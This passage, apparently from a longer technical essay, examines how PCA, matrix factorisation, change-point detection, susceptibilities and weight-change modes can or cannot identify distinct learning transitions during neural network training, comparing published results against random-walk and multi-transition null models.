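Suppose a point starts at the origin and takes one random step of length 1 at each checkpoint, in a space with far more dimensions than there are steps. Two random directions in such a space are almost exactly at right angles. The positions after s and t steps therefore have an inner product of about

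x(s) · x(t) = min(s, t),

because only the steps they share contribute. PCA scores depend on the data only through these inner products. For a walk of n steps, with n large, the score on component k is proportional to

(1/k) cos(πkt/n),

and the component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²).

The first three principal components of a random walk explain 0.61, 0.15 and 0.07 of its variance. For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues report 0.56, 0.15 and 0.07. Capturing nearly 80% of the variance in three dimensions does not by itself show that the underlying process is simple, because the same number of components captures slightly more for a random walk, which has no structure.

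The walk also has turning points. Its first score falls steadily from start to finish, while the second falls until exactly halfway through and then rises. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the two against each other gives a parabola with its vertex at the halfway point. Other pairs give more complicated loops, known as Lissajous curves. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed these shapes by simulating a walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. They also found that the variance shares for the weights of two image classifiers resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift.

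Shinn's 2023 paper on "phantom oscillations" shows that this problem extends beyond random walks to other series in which neighbouring values are similar. PCA can turn such a series into waves, sometimes distorted ones, even if nothing in it oscillates. In a commentary on Shinn's paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that PCA optimises a particular statistical property of the data, so the pattern it finds may not be the right explanation.

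### Many real transitions give the same curve

A long sequence of real transitions can produce exactly the same plot as random wandering, so the objection holds even though a neural network's falling loss and new abilities show that it isn't wandering at random.

Take the additive model with N sharp transitions, evenly spaced over the run. Let their signatures all have length 1 and be at right angles to one another. By time t, the model's outputs have changed by the sum of the signatures of all transitions so far. The inner product of the changes at two times is

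(y(s) − y₀) · (y(t) − y₀) = the number of transitions completed by both times.

This is the smaller of the two counts, as it was for the random walk. PCA therefore can't distinguish them, even though every step is now real learning.

The result can be made exact for any number of transitions. N transitions separate N + 1 quiet periods, which we can number from i = 0 to N. If each period has the same number of checkpoints, the score on component k during period i is proportional to

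cos(πk(i + ½)/(N + 1)),

and the component's share of the variance is

3 / (2N(N + 2) sin²(πk/(2N + 2))).

The next table compares these shares with the ones Hoogland and colleagues found.

| Source of the trajectory | First component | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 transitions | 64% | 17% | 9% |
| 10 transitions | 62% | 16% | 7% |
| 100 transitions | 61% | 15% | 7% |
| Long random walk | 61% | 15% | 7% |
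| Language model | 56% | 15% | 7% |
| Regression model | 65% | 8% | 5% |

The shares are almost useless for counting transitions. Five already look much like a hundred, and both look like noise.

The turning points are just as misleading. With ten transitions, the second principal-component score turns in the quiet period between the fifth and the sixth, which differs from the other quiet periods only because it lies in the middle of the record. The turn marked the only boundary when there were two transitions, but here it marks just one of nine, and which one depends on where the record begins and ends.

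This failure can happen even when the transitions are perfectly sharp and far apart, so that any one of them would be obvious in a measurement that responded to it alone. It happens because three components have to summarise too many directions, so each component blends many signatures. Giving the transitions some width changes the first few components only slightly, provided that the width is short compared with the whole run.

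The calculation suggests testing a turn by dropping the end of the run and repeating the analysis. In the ten-transition example, removing the last four transitions moves the turn to between the third and the fourth. A turn caused by a real change of direction should stay where it was. Adding extra checkpoints to one part of the run is a similar test, because it gives that part more weight in the PCA without changing the training itself.

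Real transitions differ in size and spacing, and their signatures partly overlap, which will distort the cosines. A few very large transitions can dominate the plot and produce turns that do mark real boundaries, but such a plot is hard to tell from a distorted cosine.

### Do the checks on forms answer the objection?

Hoogland and colleagues raised much of this themselves in "Pitfalls of PCA", an appendix section of the 2024 version. They say to treat Lissajous curves as the null hypothesis and that a turning point alone isn't evidence of an important event. They also warn that widely spaced checkpoints can create false corners. For example, a turn that looked like a sharp point in an earlier study of models of up to 13 billion parameters became a smooth vertex in their plots, which used more checkpoints.

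But they argue that a plot can be meaningful even if it resembles Lissajous curves. They plotted each of the model's scores against time, next to the scores of a simulated random walk, and many of the model's scores looked like waves during only part of training. A wave-like stretch may also dominate the plot and hide more informative stretches.

They therefore rely on forms and attach no meaning to a feature that appears in only one plot. They argue that the forms are real because each one appears in all three plots at once, the scores satisfy certain equations, and the distance from the model to the form has a flat minimum.

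Requiring all three plots to agree narrowly excludes the ideal random walk. Halfway through the walk, the plot of the first and second components and the plot of the second and third both have a vertex, and the osculating circles at these vertices are both centred at the origin. But the plot of the first and third components is locally straight at that moment, with neither a vertex nor a cusp, so the walk has no form there. An evenly spaced sequence of many transitions traces the same curve, so it has no form either.

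The equations come from the definition. Write g for the model's score on one component and q for the form's coordinate on the same component. If all three plots meet the conditions exactly, the first three derivatives of (g − q)² must be zero for every component. The first derivative gives

(g − q)g′ = 0,

so each score must either equal q or be momentarily constant. Hoogland and colleagues checked this for the scores that weren't near a maximum or minimum.

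| Model | Step | Component | Score | Form's coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 7,000 | 1 | 109 | 99 |
| Language | 17,700 | 1 | −31 | −21 |
| Language | 17,700 | 2 | 33 | 33 |
| Regression | 34,500 | 3 | 45 | 45 |
| Regression | 106,100 | 1 | 64 | 61 |
| Regression | 168,900 | 2 | 68 | 63 |

The agreement is fairly close, but the midpoint of an ideal random walk passes this test perfectly. Its first and third scores are both zero, the centre of the circles, and its second score is momentarily constant.

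The second derivative sets a stricter condition that they list but don't compare with their data:

g′² + (g − q)g″ = 0.

If g equals q, then g′ must also be zero, so the model's scores on all three components would have to stop changing at the moment of the form. The scores in the table were still changing. The forms can therefore only be approximate, and it matters how large a mismatch the analyst accepts.

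The flat minimum is also weaker evidence than it seems. For the squared distance from Q to be flat in their sense, its first three derivatives must be zero. This gives three equations for the three coordinates of Q, and at almost every point of a smooth three-dimensional curve they have a solution, the centre of the sphere that fits the curve best there. So some choice of Q always gives a flat minimum. But it is harder to find one when Q is taken from the circles in the plots, and the ideal random walk doesn't have one there. The check also uses the unsmoothed outputs, so smoothing alone can't explain the result.

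Together, these checks make it unlikely that smoothing or a pure random walk produced the forms. They don't show how often an uneven sequence of many transitions would pass with the same tolerances. To find out, one could simulate such sequences with the real checkpoint times, search them for forms in the same way and count how many appear.

The content of the forms provides some independent support. In the form at step 17,700, the most extreme values belong to tokens that repeat an earlier pattern in the text, and the model finished forming its induction circuit at about that step. The form at step 7,000 mainly separates tokens followed by a new word from tokens followed by the rest of the same word, which Hoogland and colleagues sum up as a rule to keep words short. But its coordinates are 99, −5 and 14, so it points almost exactly along the first principal component. The interpretation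 therefore mostly describes that component, and would hold even if nothing special happened at step 7,000.

The 2025 version includes a clearer comparison with a random walk. Hoogland and colleagues applied PCA to the vectors that the language model uses to represent positions in a text. The plots looked like Lissajous curves, but at step 6,400 the first component explained 94.2% of the variance, far above the 61% expected from a random walk. They concluded that the vectors lay roughly along a line, possibly a curved one.

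### Comparing several models in one analysis

A better way to tell a meaningful turn from an artefact is to run many models on the same inputs, put their outputs into a single PCA, and see whether the turn changes when the training data does. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, using transformers of 2.65 million parameters trained on the regression problem.

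In their version, the hidden linear rules come from a fixed set of M rules. A model can do well by memorising these rules and working out which one fits the examples. It can also do well by using ridge regression, a standard method that estimates a linear rule from the examples and so also works for rules the model has never seen. Memorising gives much better predictions when M is small, but its advantage shrinks as M grows.

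Carroll and colleagues trained 24 models, one with an unlimited supply of new rules and the rest with M ranging from 1 to 32,768. They ran 2,203 checkpoints of each model on the same 512 sequences. Each sequence required 16 predictions, so each checkpoint became a vector of 8,192 numbers. They ran a single PCA on the vectors from all the models, then marked where perfect memorising and perfect ridge regression would lie in the plot.

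The paths depended on M:

- With very few rules, models moved directly towards memorising.
- With 16 to 128 rules, they first moved towards ridge regression, then turned and ended up memorising.
- With 362 rules or more, they moved to ridge regression and stayed there.
- With 182 or 256 rules, they ended up in between.

Carroll and colleagues warn that turning points in a PCA plot needn't be meaningful, for the reasons Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein gave. They trust these turning points because another measurement supports them. For the models that turned back, the error on new rules fell as the models approached ridge regression and rose again as they moved away from it. The second component turned when the error was lowest, at about step 14,700 with 128 rules.

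This is much stronger evidence than a turn in a single trajectory. A turn that came only from the length of the record would appear at about the same place in every model, since they all trained for 150,000 steps with the same checkpoints. But these turns appeared only for some values of M, and generally came later as M increased. The positions of the two ideal solutions also made it possible to interpret the turns without interpreting the components.

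The first two components explained only 27.5% of the variance, so the plot leaves out most of what changed. Still, if the 24 models had been unrelated random walks of equal size from a common starting point, the figure would have been less than 9%. Some of the shared variation is expected, because all the models started from the same weights and learned similar tasks.

The result of the joint analysis also depends on which parts of training the experimenter samples most heavily. Carroll and colleagues combined evenly spaced checkpoints with logarithmically spaced ones. Using only the logarithmically spaced checkpoints gave a similar result, but using only the evenly spaced ones gave a fairly different one.

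### Whether to subtract the average

Standard PCA begins by subtracting the average over all checkpoints. Xu (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training*, argues against this step for trajectories of weights. Xu measures every checkpoint by its displacement from the starting weights,

x(t) = θ(t) − θ(0),

and applies PCA to these displacements without centring them. The reasoning is that the starting point is a natural zero, and that subtracting the average would remove the model's steady drift and spread it over all the components.

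The second part of this argument is wrong for the simplest kind of drift, where the weights move in a straight line, x(t) = tv. Subtracting the average gives (t − t̄)v, where t̄ is the average time. All the variation is still along v, so the first component captures 100% of it with or without centring. Centring removes the average displacement. Uncentred PCA can therefore show how far the weights have moved from the start and in which direction, while centred PCA shows how they varied during the run.

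Xu trained a language model with 51 million parameters for 10,000 steps and saved it every 200 steps. The training data mixed children's stories with a task that required recalling the value paired with a code word. At step 4,000, Xu doubled the weight of the recall task in the loss. In both seeds, the first uncentred principal component captured 78% to 81% of the squared displacement within each of the model's eight blocks of layers. Xu calls this direction the backbone and describes the trajectory as overwhelmingly one-dimensional.

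But leaving out the centring changes what to expect from a random walk. The inner products are still min(s, t), but the scores are now sine waves that start at zero, and component k has a share of

8 / (π²(2k − 1)²).

The first share is 81%. Xu also repeated the analysis after scaling every displacement to the same length, so that late checkpoints wouldn't dominate. The random-walk shares for that version follow from the zeros of a Bessel function. The table compares these shares with Xu's results for the main weights of all the blocks together.

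| Analysis | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk, centred | 61% | 15% |
| Random walk, uncentred | 81% | 9% |
| Xu's model, uncentred | 79% | Not reported |
| Random walk, uncentred and scaled | 69% | 13% |
| Xu's model, uncentred and scaled | 71–72% | 12% |

The variance shares are therefore no evidence of a preferred direction, since a walk without one gives nearly the same numbers.

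Xu also found that the weight updates over 200 steps lined up with the backbone. In one block, their cosine similarity reached about 0.32, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. But the backbone is calculated from these same updates, so some alignment is automatic. In a random walk of 50 equal steps, the earliest steps have a cosine similarity of about 0.20 with the first component. This automatic alignment explains much of what Xu found, but not all of it.

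Other findings are harder to attribute to a random walk. The updates reversed direction along the backbone at about step 5,100, not long after Xu changed the loss. For a random walk, the expected alignment shrinks towards the end but doesn't change sign. Xu also calculated separate backbones for the first 4,000 steps and the last 6,000, measuring the later displacements from step 4,000. In a random walk the two periods would share no steps, so their directions would be almost exactly at right angles. The angle was about 71 degrees in both seeds, so some of the drift persisted from one period to the next.

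## When do many measured outputs separate transitions that coincide in time?

Essential dynamics and other uses of PCA mix several transitions into each component, even when the data has no noise and many outputs are measured. Measuring many outputs can show that at least two transitions occurred, even when they nearly coincide, but working out what each one did requires further assumptions or a different kind of measurement.

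### One table, many factorisations

Suppose an analyst puts the measurements in a table Y, with one row per checkpoint and one column per output, and subtracts the starting values. With T checkpoints, d outputs and K transitions, the additive model becomes

Y = FUᵀ + E.

Each column of F holds the time course of one transition, which is its sigmoid evaluated at the T checkpoints. The matching column of U holds its signature, and E is the noise. For any invertible K × K matrix M,

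FUᵀ = (FM)(M⁻¹Uᵀ),

so the mixed time courses FM, with suitably mixed signatures, fit the data exactly as well as the true ones. Extra outputs make U longer but leave M just as free.

In the invented example from the start, learning bigrams has signature (−3, −1, −1) and time course f₁, and learning to copy has signature (0, −0.1, −2) and time course f₂. Two other components add up to the same data. The first has time course f₁ + f₂ and signature (−1.5, −0.55, −1.5), and the second has time course f₁ − f₂ and signature (−1.5, −0.45, 0.5). The second would describe a temporary change that makes the model better at bigrams and worse at copying, although no such change happened.

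PCA splits the data into components whose time courses are uncorrelated and whose signatures are orthogonal. Two transitions that each rise from 0 to 1 always have positively correlated time courses, so PCA never returns them as separate components, even from perfect data. It does find the space that the signatures span, and the number of components in noiseless data is a lower limit on the number of transitions.

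### Two transitions close together

If two transitions have the same width and the same centre, they share a single time course f. Their sum is f(u₁ + u₂)ᵀ, where u₁ and u₂ are their signatures across the outputs. However many outputs we measure, even without noise, we can recover only the total signature u₁ + u₂.

Now let the centres be a small distance δ apart. Expanding around the midpoint gives

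u₁σ(x + δ/2) + u₂σ(x − δ/2) ≈ (u₁ + u₂)σ(x) + (δ/2)(u₁ − u₂)σ′(x).

The last term is a second component with its own time course, a temporary bump whose size is proportional to δ. In a single curve, moving the centre of one sigmoid absorbs this term, leaving a remainder of order δ². With several outputs, moving the centre absorbs only the part of u₁ − u₂ that is parallel to u₁ + u₂, and the rest remains unless the two signatures are proportional.

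Detecting a separation half as large therefore takes about 4 times as many checkpoints, compared with 16 times for one curve of known width. Suppose each transition changes its own output, and the noise is 1% of that change. With one checkpoint per width, the analyst can locate each centre to within about 0.024 widths, so a gap of 0.1 widths is detectable at about three standard errors. Detecting the same gap in a single curve of known width would take about 17,000 checkpoints per width.

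This advantage is weaker when the transitions have similar signatures. If the signatures are equally long but only 10 degrees apart, the second component is about an eighth as large as it would be if the signatures were at right angles, and detecting it takes about 66 times as many checkpoints.

The test also doesn't depend on the shape of the learning pulse. A transition that changes all outputs in proportion produces one component whether its pulse is logistic, Gaussian or lopsided. But if the outputs don't change in proportion, a single transition can look like two. In the deep linear network, a mode's strength follows σ(x), while the fall in its loss follows

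1 − (1 − σ)² = σ + σ(1 − σ) = σ + σ′.

An analyst who records both would find the same temporary bump σ′ that two nearby transitions produce, and would infer two transitions about one width apart. It is safer to look for extra components among outputs of the same kind, and to check that they also appear on another scale, such as raw outputs instead of losses.

Even when there clearly are two transitions, their signatures may remain uncertain. The second component depends on the product δ(u₁ − u₂), so a small gap between very different transitions looks much like a larger gap between similar ones. For example:

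- The gap is 0.2 widths, and each transition changes only one of two outputs.
- The gap is 0.4 widths, and each transition changes both outputs, in proportions of 3:1 and 1:3.

The resulting curves differ by at most about 0.14% of the total change. With 1% measurement noise and a few dozen checkpoints, an analyst could tell that there were two transitions but not which of these descriptions was right.

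### Conditions that make the answer unique

The most direct remedy is to find a stretch of training in which only one transition is active, because all outputs then change in proportion to its signature. Transitions that nearly coincide may have no such stretch. If two logistic pulses have equal size and width, and their centres are δ widths apart, the earlier one is never more than e^δ times as fast as the later one, even far out in the tail. This limit is 2.7 when the centres are one width apart. The centres must be at least 2.9 widths apart for the earlier transition to account for 95% of the change at even one moment.

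Chemists have worked out which stretches are needed. When a chromatography column feeds a spectrometer, the instrument records a whole spectrum at each moment, so the data are a product of concentration profiles and spectra. Rolf Manne's *On the resolution problem in hyphenated chromatography* (1995) gives two theorems about a substance that overlaps with others:

- Its concentration profile is recoverable if every substance that overlaps with it also appears at some time when it is absent.
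- Its spectrum is recoverable if, for every overlapping substance, there is a time when it is present and the other is not.

Suppose substance A comes out from minute 0 to minute 10, and B from minute 6 to minute 8. The first six minutes give A's spectrum. Removing the part of the data parallel to that spectrum eliminates A's contribution and leaves B's profile over time. But B never appears alone, so its spectrum is ambiguous. Adding any multiple of A's spectrum to B's, with a matching change in A's profile, would fit the data equally well.

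In training, a transition's signature corresponds to the spectrum, and its learning pulse corresponds to the concentration profile. The analyst has to use changes between checkpoints, because a completed transition affects all later outputs. A short transition inside a long one is like B inside A. The analyst can recover the timing of the short transition and the signature of the long one, but can determine the short one's signature only up to an added multiple of the long one's. These results are only approximate because real pulses have tails.

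Constraints on sign can also help. Suppose no transition raises any measured loss, and each transition has at least one output that it alone changes, a condition called separability. That output's curve then gives the transition's time course, up to scale, and every other output's curve is a sum of these time courses with nonnegative weights. The analyst can find the single-transition outputs without knowing them in advance, because their curves are the only ones that can't be written as such a sum of curves with other shapes. David Donoho and Victoria Stodden proved a similar uniqueness theorem in 2003 for images built from parts. Their theorem also requires the collection of images to include every combination of the parts. A single training run doesn't meet this requirement, because it has no checkpoint where the later transition is complete and the earlier one hasn't begun.

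In the invented example, only bigram learning changes the first loss, but no loss responds to copying alone. The loss on repeated text falls by 3 in total, and copying accounts for 2 of that. Suppose the analyst knows which transitions affect each loss, and that neither transition raises a loss or reverses. If the two transitions have equal widths and are one width apart, the analyst can only infer that copying accounts for between 1.3 and 3 of the fall.

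If the time courses are known to be sigmoids, mixing is in principle no longer a problem, because a mixture of two different sigmoids isn't a sigmoid. But the result then depends on the assumed pulse shape again, and choosing between the candidates means relying on differences as small as the 0.14% above.

A third index can remove the ambiguity without assuming any shape. Suppose the analyst measures the same outputs in several runs, and transition k has size wₖ(r) in run r:

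Y(t, j, r) = Σₖ fₖ(t) uₖ(j) wₖ(r).

Joseph Kruskal proved in 1977 that such a decomposition is unique, up to order and scale, when

k(F) + k(U) + k(W) ≥ 2K + 2.

Here k(F) is the largest number such that every set of that many time courses is linearly independent, and k(U) and k(W) are defined the same way for signatures and sizes. For two transitions, all three must equal 2, so no two time courses, signatures or patterns of sizes may be proportional. If the transitions coincide exactly in every run, k(F) is 1 and the theorem does not apply. Differences between runs could still show that there were two transitions, but their signatures would remain mixed.

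Runs with different random seeds fit this model poorly, because the formula assumes the same time courses in every run and changing the seed also shifts the transitions' centres. One can instead stack the runs into one long table, with shared signatures and separate time courses for each run. This helps most if the transitions are further apart in some runs, or occur in the opposite order.

### How large a component must be

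When the measurements are noisy, PCA can find a component only if it is large enough. A component's size is its singular value, which is the length of its time course multiplied by the length of its signature. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves that as a table of noise plus a few such components grows, a component changes the table's largest singular values only if its own singular value exceeds a threshold. This threshold depends on the singular values of the noise.

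For independent noise, the threshold can be worked out from their formula. If the noise has variance 1/d, it is (T/d)^(1/4). Rescaling to a standard deviation of v multiplies this by v√d, which gives

v(Td)^(1/4).

For 154 checkpoints and 10,000 outputs, this is about 35v. The noise has singular values up to v(√T + √d), or about 112v. A component of 35v can still matter because it adds to noise that happens to point in the same direction.

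The next table follows from the same theory. The last two columns give the correlation between the component PCA returns and the true one.

| True singular value | Observed singular value | Accuracy of time course | Accuracy of signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35v | 112v | 0 | 0 |
| 50v | 115v | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 100v | 143v | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 200v | 224v | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The time course becomes clear much sooner than the signature because it has 154 entries to estimate, while the signature has 10,000. An analyst may therefore know quite well when a change happened but have only a rough idea of which outputs it affected.

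A component can also be detectable but too poorly estimated to use. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, derived the cut-off that minimises the error when reconstructing a table from its larger components. For a table of this shape, the cut-off is an observed singular value of about 145v, which corresponds to a true one of about 103v. Including a component below the cut-off adds more noise than signal. If the noise level is unknown, they approximate the cut-off as about 1.46 times the median singular value.

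A step halfway through the run reaches the detection threshold if it typically changes each output by 0.057v. A single output would need to change by about 0.5v to reach the corresponding change-point threshold. For two nearly coincident transitions, the threshold applies to the much smaller second component. If their signatures are at right angles, each typically changes an output by v, and there are four checkpoints per width, the centres must be about two-thirds of a width apart to reach the threshold. Separating transitions half that far apart takes 16 times as many outputs, provided the new ones carry as much signal and have independent noise.

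Real noise is rarely independent from one checkpoint to the next. If the errors at neighbouring checkpoints have a correlation of 0.8, slow drifts in the noise are three times as large as they would be with independent errors, and PCA finds slow waves in the noise with singular values of roughly 300v. Rescaling the rows to undo the correlation removes these waves, but it also shrinks slow transitions to about a third of their size. A slow transition therefore needs a singular value of about 106v before rescaling, instead of 35v, to stand out from the noise.

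Noise shared between outputs is a bigger problem. If a fluctuation that moves every output together accounts for just 1% of the noise variance, it forms a component of about 124v, which is well above the detection threshold even though it isn't a transition. Adding outputs doesn't help, because the shared component grows as fast as the components of real transitions.

Below the threshold, the direction of the leading component can be uncorrelated with the signal. *The price of ignorance* (2022) shows this for a broad class of noise in the limit of large tables. The signal may also appear in a lower component. *When are the most informative components for inference also the principal components?* (2013) shows that if the noise singular values fall into separate bands, a component related to the signal can appear in a gap between bands while the top components contain no information about it.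 Such bands could arise if some checkpoints were much noisier than others, and an analyst who kept only the first three components would then miss the transition.

### What change-point methods gain from many outputs

PCA has to discover the time course as well as the signature. High-dimensional change-point methods assume that the time course is a step, which makes smaller changes detectable. Kim, Lee and Lin (2024), in *Bayesian optimal change point detection in high-dimensions*, report limits that Enikeeva and Harchaoui derived in 2019 for at most one change and independent noise. Let Δ be the vector of changes in units of the noise, L the effective segment length from the definition of energy, and s the number of outputs that change. Up to constants, detection requires

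- L‖Δ‖² ≥ √(d log(d log T)) for dense changes, which affect more than about √d outputs;
- L‖Δ‖² ≥ s log(d/s) for sparse changes, which affect fewer.

With both constants set to 1, a step halfway through the 154 checkpoints is detectable if it typically changes each of 10,000 outputs by 0.029v, about half the change required for PCA. If only ten outputs change, each must change by about 0.42v to be detectable with a method designed for sparse changes, or by 0.92v under the dense criterion. The dense threshold is higher because the method adds up noise from thousands of outputs that never changed.

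Kim and colleagues test each output separately and keep the strongest evidence. Their guarantee allows correlated outputs and several changes. It requires a large enough change in at least one output, but doesn't depend on how many outputs change. The method can therefore find a transition confined to one skill, but it may miss a slight change spread across all outputs.

Window size also matters for transitions that nearly coincide, because this moving-sum method never reports two changes less than one window apart. The evidence for each output would still show which outputs changed first, but taking the maximum over outputs discards that information.

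Some transitions might change how outputs vary together without changing their averages. These are much harder to detect. According to Yu, detecting them requires the distance to the next change to grow in proportion to the number of outputs. For 100 outputs and a covariance change as large as the noise variance, that means on the order of 100 checkpoints on each side of the transition.

### Susceptibilities

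Another approach is to measure something that different transitions affect more distinctly. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, measure how each part of a model would respond to a slight change in its training data. They call this response a susceptibility. For a component C, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text), and a token y in context x, it is

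χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L].

Here ℓ_xy is the loss on that token, L is the average loss, and φ_C is the rise in average loss when only C's weights vary. The covariance is over random weight settings near the checkpoint, sampled as for the LLC. Relative to the component's average, a negative value suggests that C helps to predict the token, and a positive value suggests that C suppresses it.

They computed susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of the small language model, using 20,000 tokens from each of their datasets, and applied PCA to each layer. The first component accounted for 95% of the variance in one layer and 99% in the other, and it mostly reflected where words begin and end. The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, yet it separated the heads of the induction circuit from all the others in four seeds. Other methods had already identified these heads, so the match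 is good evidence that this small component is meaningful.

They also tracked each head's response to each dataset throughout training. One component singled out the second-layer heads that predict common phrases, and another the induction heads. The two groups develop over overlapping periods but respond differently to the data.

Baker and colleagues show that the table of susceptibilities is a product of two matrices. One describes how strongly each dataset contains various patterns, and the other how strongly each head responds to them. They note that methods like PCA can recover only linear combinations of these patterns, so the factorisation problem remains. Data collected over training have a third index, the checkpoint, in addition to dataset and head. By Kruskal's theorem, the decomposition could be unique if each transition had a fixed pattern of heads and of data, but Baker and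 colleagues stack datasets and checkpoints into a single index.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, separated two overlapping developments in the same model by grouping tokens. Susceptibilities for spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, began to shift around step 1,000. Susceptibilities for tokens that repeat earlier text stayed small until about step 2,000, then rose slowly until shortly before step 10,000, when they began to rise faster. By step 9,000, spacing tokens that follow other spacing tokens had formed a separate cluster, which later became the "spacing fin". A token's position in the fin depends on how many spaces precede it, so the model seems to count them, but how it does so is unknown.

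This grouping works because the chosen tokens respond mainly to one development. It relies on categories the researchers defined beforehand, and a token in one category may still respond to several transitions. The broad arrangement of the categories was similar in four seeds, even though the heads involved differed.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found groups of tokens without defining them first. It computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, linked each token to those with the most similar responses, and searched for sets with many internal links and few external ones. This produced 510 clusters, including exponents in mathematics and full stops in abbreviations. PCA could not have given each cluster its own component, because there are far more clusters than attention heads. The clusters remained coherent in models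 with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

Gordon and colleagues studied trained models, so they didn't measure when these clusters formed. Their theory predicts that the response to a pattern is close to zero until the model develops structure for it. Repeating the measurement across checkpoints could therefore give hundreds of fairly specific time courses.

### Modes of weight change

Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, starts from the changes in weights between checkpoints and asks what each direction of change does to the outputs. Let vₜ be the change in all the weights from checkpoint t to the next. A singular value decomposition writes it as

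vₜ = Σₖ aₖ(t) mₖ,

where the directions mₖ, called modes, are at right angles and stay fixed, and the amplitudes aₖ(t) vary over training. Multiplying each mode by the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights gives its approximate effect on the outputs at that moment.

The modes needn't correspond to transitions, because this decomposition, like PCA, arbitrarily requires them to be at right angles to each other. Working with changes does avoid the smooth waves that PCA finds in a random walk, because each mode of such a walk would mostly be a single step, and the modes would be ordered from the longest step to the shortest.

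Honarvar tested the method on 51 checkpoints of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, which give 50 modes. On held-out texts, the 20 modes with the largest effects on the outputs reproduced 97% of the variation in how the output scores changed during training. The top five reproduced 73%, but the five with the most weight movement reproduced only 13%, so large weight movements are a poor guide to what the model is learning.

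However, predictions made from those 20 modes never matched the trained model's next token. The 97% figure depends on all 50,304 possible tokens, whereas the prediction depends only on the highest score. With 101 checkpoints and 80 of the resulting 100 modes, the predictions agreed 64% of the time, compared with 97% when Honarvar used the complete weight changes. A transition that affects only a few important predictions could easily fall among the modes left out.

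Honarvar tested whether the leading modes matter for learning in small transformers trained on induction, the kind of copying that an induction circuit performs. Honarvar trained a model, found its modes, then restarted training from the same initial weights while blocking all movement along selected modes.

| Blocked during training | Accuracy on new examples at step 7,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% |
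| The mode with the largest output effect | 29.8% |
| A mode with similar weight movement but less output effect | 89.1% |
| The leading mode with its weights shuffled within each layer's tensors | 95.7% |

These averages over five seeds are strong evidence that learning this task depends on particular coordinated changes. But blocking the top five modes, which left accuracy at 38.6%, did less damage than blocking only the top one. The task also involved only one ability, so the experiment didn't test whether modes can separate two transitions.

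The modes depend on when the experimenter saved checkpoints. In a similar induction task, Honarvar compared the five leading modes from checkpoints 100 steps apart with the five from checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Their overlap was only 0.53, where 1 means that the two sets span the same space. A handful of modes was still enough in both cases. Honarvar didn't test whether the same modes recur in other runs or become active in the same order.

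## What appears when the loss is split by token and by weight direction?

An analyst can track the loss on each token of a test text separately, and also divide the change in that loss among the directions in which the weights moved. Both methods reveal far more transitions than the average loss curve does. It is harder to confirm that each one is a real event, or to group them into stages.

### Tokens that depend on one skill or several

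Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a network's knowledge comes in pieces, called quanta, which the network either has or lacks, and that it learns the most frequently used quanta first. If the frequencies follow a power law, so does the total loss, as in the solvable model that Nam and colleagues describe.

They first tried this on a task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to predict whether a particular three of 100 random bits contained an odd number of ones, without being told which three. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. The drops came at different times, and the average loss fell smoothly.

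Michaud and colleagues compared seven Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens of real text. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell over several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call a token monogenic if predicting it depends on one quantum and polygenic if it depends on several. These curves show loss against model size, not training time. They had only one run at each size, so they caution that a sharp drop could be noise. They think their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete, because a smooth process might explain the many gradual curves more simply.

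They also looked for the quanta directly. The gradient of a token's loss lists how strongly that loss responds to each weight, and they grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients. Many groups were coherent, such as one for continuing a numerical sequence. According to the theory, group size should fall as rank to the power −1.08, and they measured an exponent of about −1.24. But this is weak evidence because the method is imprecise. On the task with 500 subtasks, it gave about −1.1 when the true exponent was −1.4.

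Later papers disagree about how literally to take the idea. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that researchers have to look for quanta after the fact, often find ones that don't match any interpretable skill, and usually treat them as independent. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power law of subtasks from first principles, but its model suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) still uses the discrete version of the idea to explain why a more expressive architecture should learn more efficiently.

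If a prediction needs two skills, its loss can fall in two steps. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) built tasks where the height of each step can be calculated. In these tasks, the answer is 0 if two hidden parities are both 1, and otherwise it is 1. A network that has learned neither parity has a loss of at least 0.81 bits, because the answer is 1 three quarters of the time. A network that has learned one parity can predict the answer with certainty when that parity is 0. When that parity is 1, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the loss averages half a bit across the two cases. In their experiment, the loss on one such task levelled off near half a bit after the network learned one parity, and fell again when it learned the other.

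### One sigmoid per token

Wang and colleagues followed individual tokens during training, on a much larger scale. They fitted a single falling sigmoid to each token's loss and called its centre τ the learning time. They let the size of the drop be negative so the curve could also describe forgetting. The horizontal axis is the training step, the amount of data or the size of the model.

| Horizontal axis | Runs | Model size (parameters) | Training data per run |
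|---|---|---|---|
| Training step | 1, plus 2 for comparison | 1.5 billion | 300 billion tokens |
| Amount of data | 50 | 290 million | 1 to 35 billion tokens |
| Model size | 60 | About 400 million to 6 billion | 10 billion tokens |

The largest model and the longest run therefore belong to different experiments. Only the first row covers changes within a single training run. In the other two rows, a token's curve connects results from separate runs, so its "learning time" is an amount of data or a model size.

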